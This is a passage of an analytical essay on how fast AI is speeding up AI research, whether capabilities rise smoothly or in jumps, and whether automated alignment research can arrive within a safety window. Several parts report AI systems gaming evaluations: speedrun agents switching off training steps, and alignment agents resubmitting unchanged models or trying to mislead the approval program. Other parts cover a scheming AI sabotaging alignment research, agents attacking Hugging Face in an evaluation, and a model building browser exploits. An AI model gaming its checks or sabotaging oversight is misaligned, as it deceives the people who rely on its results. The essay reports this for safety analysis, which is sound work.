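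Extra code may also be worth less than the code people wrote before. Anthropic says that staff use Claude for jobs nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools and doing long-postponed cleanup. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, but if nobody would have spent that time on it, Claude did not save the company four years of research.

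Faster coding doesn't shorten the experiments, and researchers still have to choose which ones are worth running. Anthropic considers this judgement the main advantage its people still have.

Surveys don't reliably measure the overall gain, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey the company relied on had too small a sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, found a median self-reported gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI made experienced programmers slower.

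### Picking the low apples

Another way to measure AI's contribution is to leave an agent alone with a research problem and see how far it gets. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why such tests can look impressive and still mean little for the speed of progress. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm, the share still unpicked is:

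remaining = h·e^(−pH − qA) + (1 − h)·e^(−pH)

h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and p and q measure how quickly each finds apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

If agents are cheap and can reach a fifth of the apples, they soon pick that fifth, and spending more on them achieves nothing. The company then does best to go back to paying people, who reduce what remains by the same proportion per dollar as before. Each generation of AI models therefore brings a one-time gain, whereas standard growth models predict a lasting increase in speed. Cunningham and Shetty expect actual progress to be smoother than this, because new AI models arrive often and discoveries by people open up new work for agents.

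The standard models also assume that two AI researchers do about twice as much as one, apart from some duplicated effort. If the apple-picking model is right, a second copy finds almost nothing new, and running millions of copies would not produce the explosion in research labour that short estimates of the window assume. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve a frontier algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. A company could get this gain on each of its many algorithms, but only once per generation of models.

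Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's reach by its time horizon. In their model, improvement sustains itself if each doubling of the horizon lets agents find enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond agents' current reach, which nobody knows.

Agents have found some improvements that experts had missed. Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system made a key piece of the code for training its Gemini models 23% faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. People are more likely to publicise successes than failures, so these examples don't show what a typical attempt achieves.

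### The speedrun test

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a fairer comparison. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of their ideas have since been used in much larger models. One is the Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model's parameters.

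Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow to moderate in depth, meaning that none was novel or a breakthrough. But most recent ideas from people were of similar depth, so four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower. One agent found that the code silently ignored a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded the four successes or how closely people directed the agents.

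METR ran the agents itself for *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), which measures how much money someone can spend on an agent before the same money spent on people would bring a larger improvement. To estimate what people cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then started six agent runs from a record set in March 2026 and spent more than $10,000 on them. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains were random noise that disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5% according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, compared with about $250,000 for all the human effort put into the contest. The speedrun's maintainer thought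 about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough to adopt. Some models tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

If software efficiency doubles twice a year, as the reference band assumes, a 1.5% improvement equals about four days of progress. This is a small gain for one of the strongest public models of mid-2026.

The gain from METR's agents is also far smaller than the one Anthropic reports on a similar-sounding task. For every new model, Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code for training a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The apple-picking model may explain the difference. METR's agents started from code that dozens of people had spent two years improving, whereas Anthropic's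 test presumably starts from code with many easy improvements left. The labs' tests are also small. According to *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a post by Prime Intellect, an AI company that runs its own speedrun tests, Anthropic's internal evaluation of automated AI research optimises a model on a single machine with ordinary processors.

METR's test probably understates what AI can do for a company. It left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, as well as people working with AI, which is how most research happens. METR expects that a more efficient setup would have lowered the agents' costs but probably not increased their largest speed-up. On the other hand, the speedrun may suit agents better than frontier research does, since a run takes under two minutes and gives a clear score. Companies may also have trained their models on the contest.

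### Open-ended research

Much AI research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested agents on this kind of work. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each paper, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

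The study covers only two papers, and six days is a short time for a research project. Still, its results agree with Anthropic's account of Claude as strong at carrying out well-specified experiments and weaker at deciding what to investigate. If AI progress depends on finding new directions, these results matter more for the loop than the speedrun does. Anthropic argues that progress mostly doesn't depend on this, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

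If AI were already greatly speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the rate of public discoveries from around January 2026. It found that discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but it found no dramatic acceleration in improvements to algorithms and other optimisations. All three kinds of work are fairly easy to check, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain where AI helps most. METR warns that AI companies may be keeping some discoveries private, and they have the most reason to hide the optimisations most relevant to the alignment research window.

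Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, so AI doing more of the research may not be the cause.

### What the present speed-up would do to the reference band

The effect on the window depends on how much AI raises researchers' output and how much labour contributes to research. The table combines the self-reported gains with three weights for labour, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. It also assumes that compute keeps supplying two doublings a year and that only software progress speeds up.

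| Gain in researchers' output | Labour is a third of research input | Labour is half | Labour is the only input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 11.3 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 10.6 months | 9.9 months | 8 months |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9.3 months | 8 months | 4.8 months |

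The last column ignores experiments and is too optimistic about speed. In the other two, present AI shortens the crossing from a year to between 8 and 11 months. Even these figures may exaggerate the effect, because AI has probably already sped up recent progress somewhat. They fit Todd's judgement in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

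A six-month crossing would require software to improve three times as fast as it has recently. If labour makes up a third of research input, researchers would have to produce 27 times as much, and if it makes up half, 9 times as much. None of the surveys reports a gain close to either figure.

But AI would keep improving as it crossed the band. If its contribution kept growing by 9% a point, researchers' output would rise nearly fivefold between the bottom and the top. Starting from a fourfold gain, with labour weighted at a third, AI would cross the band in about 8 months instead of 9.3, or somewhat longer if improvements also became harder to find. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters considered a larger acceleration. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong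 records of prediction, gave 8%. At that pace, AI would cross the reference band in four months.

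## Whether capabilities have risen smoothly or in jumps

At its current level, AI's help with research would shorten the time needed to cross the reference band by a few months. A sudden leap in capabilities, which proponents of the sharp left turn argument expect, could eliminate the alignment research window. If AI is prone to leaps that large, some might appear in past models' scores.

A steep rise on one test doesn't show a jump in general ability, because developers can train for the test. Also, if the questions are all about equally hard, scores stay low until a model is good enough to answer most of them, and later models all score well. A jump in general ability would put one model years ahead of the trend on many unrelated tests at once. The size of the jump in years is the gap between the model's score and the trend, divided by the trend's yearly rise.

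### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI points out that models usually reach the ceiling of a benchmark within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers enough time to show a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out how hard each one is from the results of models tested on several, which puts a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150.

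Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change could have happened anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024, and the rate could have increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1.

The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight trend shapes to early scores and checked how well each predicted later ones. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. In a newer Epoch AI fit, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6. In September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for the rest.

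That step equaled about nine months of progress at the old pace and covers roughly a quarter of the reference band, which is about 18 points wide. A jump equal to three years of progress at today's pace would be about 42 points, roughly the gap between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Progress after the step was even. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them scored within about two points of the trend line, equivalent to about two months of progress. The latest records are further from it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

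| Step | Points above the earlier trend | Size in time at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 4.7 | 9 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3.7 | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 6.1 | 5 months |

The lower two rows compare new scores with a trend from an older version of the index. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, but this moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. Astra scored 19 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier. That rate, about 18 points a year, is somewhat faster than the trend, but Astra's score was within the range that Epoch AI's fit allowed for a new record. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range.

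Two records in a row above the line could mean that the trend is bending upwards. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is "just one data point". The website Globaia reports that METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which would fit an upward bend. But the newest scores may also depend on the method. Tim H (2026) claims in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index changes with how perfect scores are treated. If so, the effect is probably largest for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

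Neither model left everyone else behind in the way Soares imagines one team's system would. Epoch AI gives only a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in the same month.

The index may exaggerate how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI's April report found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools. The measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. However, WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

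### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons give a second record of progress, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are measured. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The horizon is the human working time at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

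METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. Its author expects this faster pace to be temporary, slowing in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of companies' compute and they can no longer expand it so quickly.

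Horizon estimates are too imprecise to reveal a modest jump. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or about ten months of progress at the fastest of these rates. METR then enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals considerably.

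The larger task set already has too few long tasks to measure the newest models. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, it has too few failures to show where its success rate would fall to one half, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In METR (2026), correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling (a month of progress), and those of earlier models by less.

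METR's series can't show whether the models of late 2026 made a leap, and it can't show much about breadth either. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A leap across many fields would have to show up in these weak areas too.

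Whether growth is exponential or faster is also disputed. On the data available in March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted far better than growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. *AI 2027* argued for faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support for this in METR's measure, but more when AI is compared with how reliably people complete tasks of the same length. Epoch AI's comparison of trend shapes found that several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the two straight lines, though the forecasts from these trends differ greatly.

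### Two rises that look sudden

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score comes from the Standard harness, a plain interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

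The rise looks less abrupt when scores are converted to odds of success, which spread out the results near 0% and 100%. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 3 to 7 for Claude Opus 5 in late July (a score of 30%), and 5 to 3 for Astra. They roughly tripled every month, both before and after July. The conversion is crude because the score also depends on how few moves a model makes, and three models are very few to identify a trend from. Still, the results look more like fast, steady improvement than a single leap in September.

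Scores on this test also depend heavily on the setup. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. It adds that many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, which made the gain look far larger than it was. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that similar settings helped Sol too. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

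Earlier models therefore scored low partly because the interface limited what they could remember. The harness can't explain the whole rise, since the 0.5% and the 62.7% both come from ARC Prize's like-for-like comparison. The nature of the games may explain more of it. ARC Prize found something close to an on-off pattern, in which a model that works out how a game operates then plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games AI could solve. Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. If understanding is nearly all or nothing within each game, a modest gain in ability can turn many failures into successes at once.

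ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities. That may be right about learning unfamiliar environments, but across the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra was only about three months ahead of the trend, so it doesn't count as a leap across many tasks.

The evidence for a jump is harder to dismiss in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that models had exceeded the institute's own trend on cyber tasks. According to OpenAI figures reported by the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 42.4% on a test called ExploitGym, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier, and 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5%. These are the company's own results, and a score of 100% shows only that the test has become too easy. But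 METR also found that people and AI are discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before, and that finding doesn't rely on a benchmark.

Hacking scores rose over several models, so the gains are better described as a faster trend than as a jump. They matter for the alignment research window even if general ability rises smoothly, because hacking may be the skill that takes AI to the top of the band.

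A smooth rise in skill can also have sudden effects. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. It failed to do the same with Chrome, although they think a stronger model or better prompting might succeed. Because an attack either works or doesn't, a slight improvement in skill can take a model from doing no damage to being able to compromise a browser with 200 million users.

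### What a smooth trend leaves open

Ability may rise unevenly even when the index rises in a straight line. *General capability*, a forum post about how people plot AI progress, compares the index to IQ. Modelling assumptions fix the size of a point, so the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. METR's measure has the same problem, since doubling from one hour to two may be much easier or harder than doubling from one month to two. A small step on either scale could in principle include the ability that makes AI dangerous.

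Past progress is evidence against jumps as large as the no-window view requires. Companies changed their training methods substantially when they introduced reasoning models, and the immediate gain was equal to about nine months of progress. Anyone who expects the next new method to bring several years of progress at once has to explain why it would be so different. Soares would answer that the decisive change happens when AI becomes general enough, and that no model has reached that point. Data on existing models can't test this claim.

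The available measurements of AI capabilities are incomplete and could miss a jump. METR's time-horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, and models are reaching perfect scores on some of the tests that distinguish the strongest models from the rest. The data also include few models that companies keep private, so a jump inside a company could go unnoticed until release. Even a large jump might take time to confirm. Epoch AI acknowledges that its work on detecting accelerations focused on the simple case of a single break in the trend, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

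A smooth trend also doesn't guarantee that developers will get to use a narrow band. The thirteen record-setting reasoning models raised the index by about two points at a time, or half a doubling of effective compute, and Fable 5.2 raised it by five. If the band were a quarter of a doubling wide, an ordinary release would skip it without breaking the trend. A developer might avoid this by testing unfinished versions during training. To skip the reference band, the next model would have to raise the record by 18 points, more than three times as much as Fable 5.2 did.

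Even with a wider band, a developer could not tell from the trend where its next model will be. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record was 8 points wide in June 2026, at the end of its data, or nearly half the width of the reference band. A developer that wants to stop near the top of the band would need to measure each model as it trains.

Smooth progress can also be fast. At 14 points a year, AI would cross the 18-point reference band in about 15 months. It would take 12 months at the rate between GPT-5 and Astra, and about 8 months at the rate between Astra and Fable 5.2, though that last rate rests on only two scores. METR's measure gives a similar spread. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working month, about 170 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. That would take two years if horizons double every seven months, or ten months if they double every 89 days.

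## Whether help with alignment arrives early enough and grows fast enough

A fifteen-month window is better than an eight-month one only if people and AI systems do more alignment research in it. If AI mostly sped up capabilities research during a long window and helped little with alignment, the extra months would add little beyond what human researchers could do by themselves.

Carlsmith names two ways AI help with alignment could come too late. In "uneven capability arrival", AI becomes able to do safety work much later than it becomes able to automate capabilities research, so the capabilities loop is already running while the safety loop still depends on people. In "inadequate time", too little time remains between AI becoming useful for safety and the capabilities loop ending in catastrophe, even without this gap. He also worries about "inadequate investment", where companies have useful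 AI but put too few resources into safety.

Delays in getting help are especially harmful when progress accelerates. In the earlier example of an accelerating crossing, the first two of the four doublings take 4.5 of the 5.6 months. If AI starts helping with alignment only after those two, half of the band is still left to cross, but only about five weeks of the window remain.

### Research that people can check and research that they can't

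AI help is likely to arrive later for research that people find hard to judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge "number-go-up" research, which is common in capabilities work, by whether a measurement improved. They judge "normal science", such as biology or physics, by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right. Neither experiments nor proofs can settle the questions in "conceptual research", so people can only think them through. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

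A lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers can measure how often a model lies under pressure, and others can repeat the measurement. But it is a conceptual question whether a low rate of lying in tests means that a far more capable successor would be honest when it could seize power, and nobody can safely test this. AI is easiest to train on work that a computer can score, so it will probably become good at capabilities research before it becomes good at conceptual work.

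Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI help with alignment could be wrong as well as late. Capabilities researchers can find mistakes by repeatedly training a model, testing it and changing the training, and most sciences expose mistakes through similar repetition. But in alignment, a mistaken conclusion that a system is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the error. They expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human errors, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

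Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose each of five tests misses a scheming model half the time. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it about 3% of the time, but if they share a flaw, all five miss it half the time. A company that wrongly assumes independence will be far too confident, even if it reports every result correctly. AI labour can multiply the number of tests without adding much independent evidence, so the amount of research done in a window can overstate the value of that research.

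Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks automated experiments can help with the work that people can't check directly. For example, AI could run a huge number of experiments on whether models that behave well on tasks people can check also behave well on tasks people can't check. It could also test ways of using AI to help people judge research, and ways of catching models that scheme. Under this plan, developers automate the experimental work first and use it to make AI trustworthy enough for the conceptual work. The plan needs enough time for both stages before AI leaves the band.

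Experimental alignment research also needs someone to decide what the experiments should measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups this decision with conceptual research and says it is often the hardest part of experimental work. He expects AI to become good at the rest of the experimental work as a by-product of capabilities research, because the two need very similar abilities. So he sees little reason to speed up this automation, and more reason to develop better measurements for it to aim at. If he is right, AI help will arrive unevenly within alignment research, with plenty for running experiments and much less for choosing them.

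### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested the experimental half of this picture. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as people may have to do with AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

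When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a full-sized product, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's own training system, the improvement was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics test but only 0.47 on a coding test.

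A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small public models:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
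- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results through a forum and a leaderboard. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

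Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. Raising a model from 40% to 70% on a test, for example, closes half of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests. This is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

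For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours and one attempt. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

This comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the agents could revise their methods and the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. In Anthropic's chart for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best person closed about two thirds of the gap. Chen and colleagues see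 the result as evidence that people could choose the tests, let agents search for methods and then refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct comparison.

Runs that started from a human idea did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction, with 30 of each. This suggests that agents don't need a person's starting idea once they have a good test to aim at, but it doesn't show that they could have designed the test.

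Cheating was rare, but it shows a weakness of relying on scores. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. In others, they imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that approved methods. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined system might manipulate the evaluation.

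The experiment closest to what a developer would do during the window used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to produce training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used only about 2,400 training examples. The 65% probably overstates how well the method works, because the agent was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score.

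The two models were also very close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. A two-point gap corresponds to less than half a doubling of effective compute, or about six weeks of progress at today's pace. The result supports a chain in which each model aligns a slightly better one, but it provides little evidence about bigger steps.

Chen and colleagues list other limits. Their results cover only faults that public tests or automated audits can measure, and these are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They did not check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real product goes through. Stronger human researchers with more time might also have done better. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title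 makes a narrower claim. Anthropic ran both this study and the April one, but it has released the code, so outsiders can repeat the work.

### Whether the same bottlenecks slow alignment research

Scarce compute, slow experiments and human review are the main reasons to expect the window to last years. But alignment researchers also need compute, wait for training runs and rely on people to check results. If a bottleneck halves the speed of both capabilities and alignment research, the window becomes twice as long, but the same amount of alignment research gets done in it.

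How far this symmetry holds depends on what limits each kind of work. Suppose a chip shortage halves the number of experiments everyone can run, so AI takes 12 months to cross the band instead of 6, and people can check 40 alignment results a month in either case.

| Alignment work | Total in the 6-month window | Total in the 12-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, at 100 or 50 a month | 600 | 600 |
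| Results that people check, at 40 a month | 240 | 480 |
| AI reasoning that needs few chips, at 100 arguments a month | 600 | 1,200 |

The longer window adds no experiments, but people can check 80% of the results instead of 40%, and AI can do twice as much work that needs little compute. If slow human review had caused the delay instead, alignment reviewers might also work at half speed. They would then check 20 results a month for 12 months, or 240 in total, so the extra six months would not increase the amount of checked research.

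A deliberate slowdown is better than either kind of bottleneck, because the developer can move chips from capabilities research to alignment. Finnveden's estimate of tens of thousands of AI researchers per month of lead depends on the developer doing this. But in the example, people would still check only 480 results in a 12-month window, no matter how many more experiments the developer ran.

Developers could also move some chips to alignment research without slowing down much. If alignment research had 5% of a company's compute, doubling its share would take about a twentieth of what capabilities research uses. A shortage of compute for alignment at such a company would mostly reflect its priorities. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate that the number of full-time researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI rose from about 100 when GPT-1 was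 released to about 600 in 2025, but most resources still went into making AI faster, smarter and cheaper.

Carlsmith discusses a similar symmetry in the difficulty of checking AI's work. Companies struggle to evaluate this work in many fields, which slows the automation of capabilities research too and gives them a commercial reason to solve the problem. He finds only limited comfort in this, because mistakes in other fields may matter less, and companies may not automate the rest of science until too late in the takeoff. The symmetry would not hold for a scheming AI, which could do capabilities research well while sabotaging alignment research or holding back its best ideas.

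### What different alignment tasks need

Some alignment research would hardly slow down if chips were scarce. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours on a single chip. Testing the results and running the agents takes more compute, but the total is still trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The table roughly classifies the main kinds of work.

| Work | Compute | Elapsed time | Needs the next model? |
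|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure and which projects to pursue | Little | Depends on human judgement | No |
| Auditing training data and practice environments | Some | Days | No |
| Trying training methods on small models | Little | Hours per method | No |
| Testing agents on long tasks or in large groups | A lot | Days or weeks per test | For its new failures |
| Checking that good behaviour survives further training | A lot | Weeks | Yes, for a final answer |
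| Aligning the next model and assessing its safety | A lot | Days to weeks | Yes |

Long tests would slow the agents down. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and they worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If testing one method took three days, five agents would need 90 days instead of two to test 150 methods. That is a quarter of the window at today's pace, and more than the whole window at ten times that pace.

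A company could run all 150 tests at once and finish in three days, but then the agents couldn't learn from earlier results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that some alignment research has to happen in sequence.

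Failures among groups of agents are even harder to test for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the behaviours behind a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper concludes that current alignment tests don't look for most of those behaviours and would probably have missed them anyway, because testing takes so much time and skilled labour. It identifies both human effort and compute as bottlenecks for safety work. This supports the symmetry argument for the kind of testing that matters most for autonomous systems.

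Work on the next model can't start until at least an unfinished version exists. Sonnet 5 could practise on Opus 4.8 only because Anthropic had already trained an early version. The failure of the April method on a production model also shows why results from small models aren't enough. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next one is scheming, so part of the work starts again with every model, however much time was available earlier in the window.

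A pause between training a model and using it for research would help because it sets aside time for this work. Anthropic's 14-day wait is long enough to run Sonnet 5's 60-hour search five times. That wait is useful for finding failures that show up in short tests, but much less useful for failures that take days of agent work to observe.

### The order in which help and danger arrive

Evidence on AI's research judgement is less encouraging than the results on measurable faults. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The test used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences after discussion. Another researcher would agree with their choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected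 from guessing, although both were among the strongest models at other work.

The test is small, with an uncertainty of about ten percentage points for each model, so it can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. The people agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Developers would have trouble training AI on judgements that noisy, which is one reason to expect this ability to arrive late.

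*Aligning Autoresearch*, published at the end of October 2026, provides similar evidence. It studied how people direct research agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents aren't good enough at finding places where an AI has exploited a flaw in its task. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas were unnecessary, because their agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen and validated.

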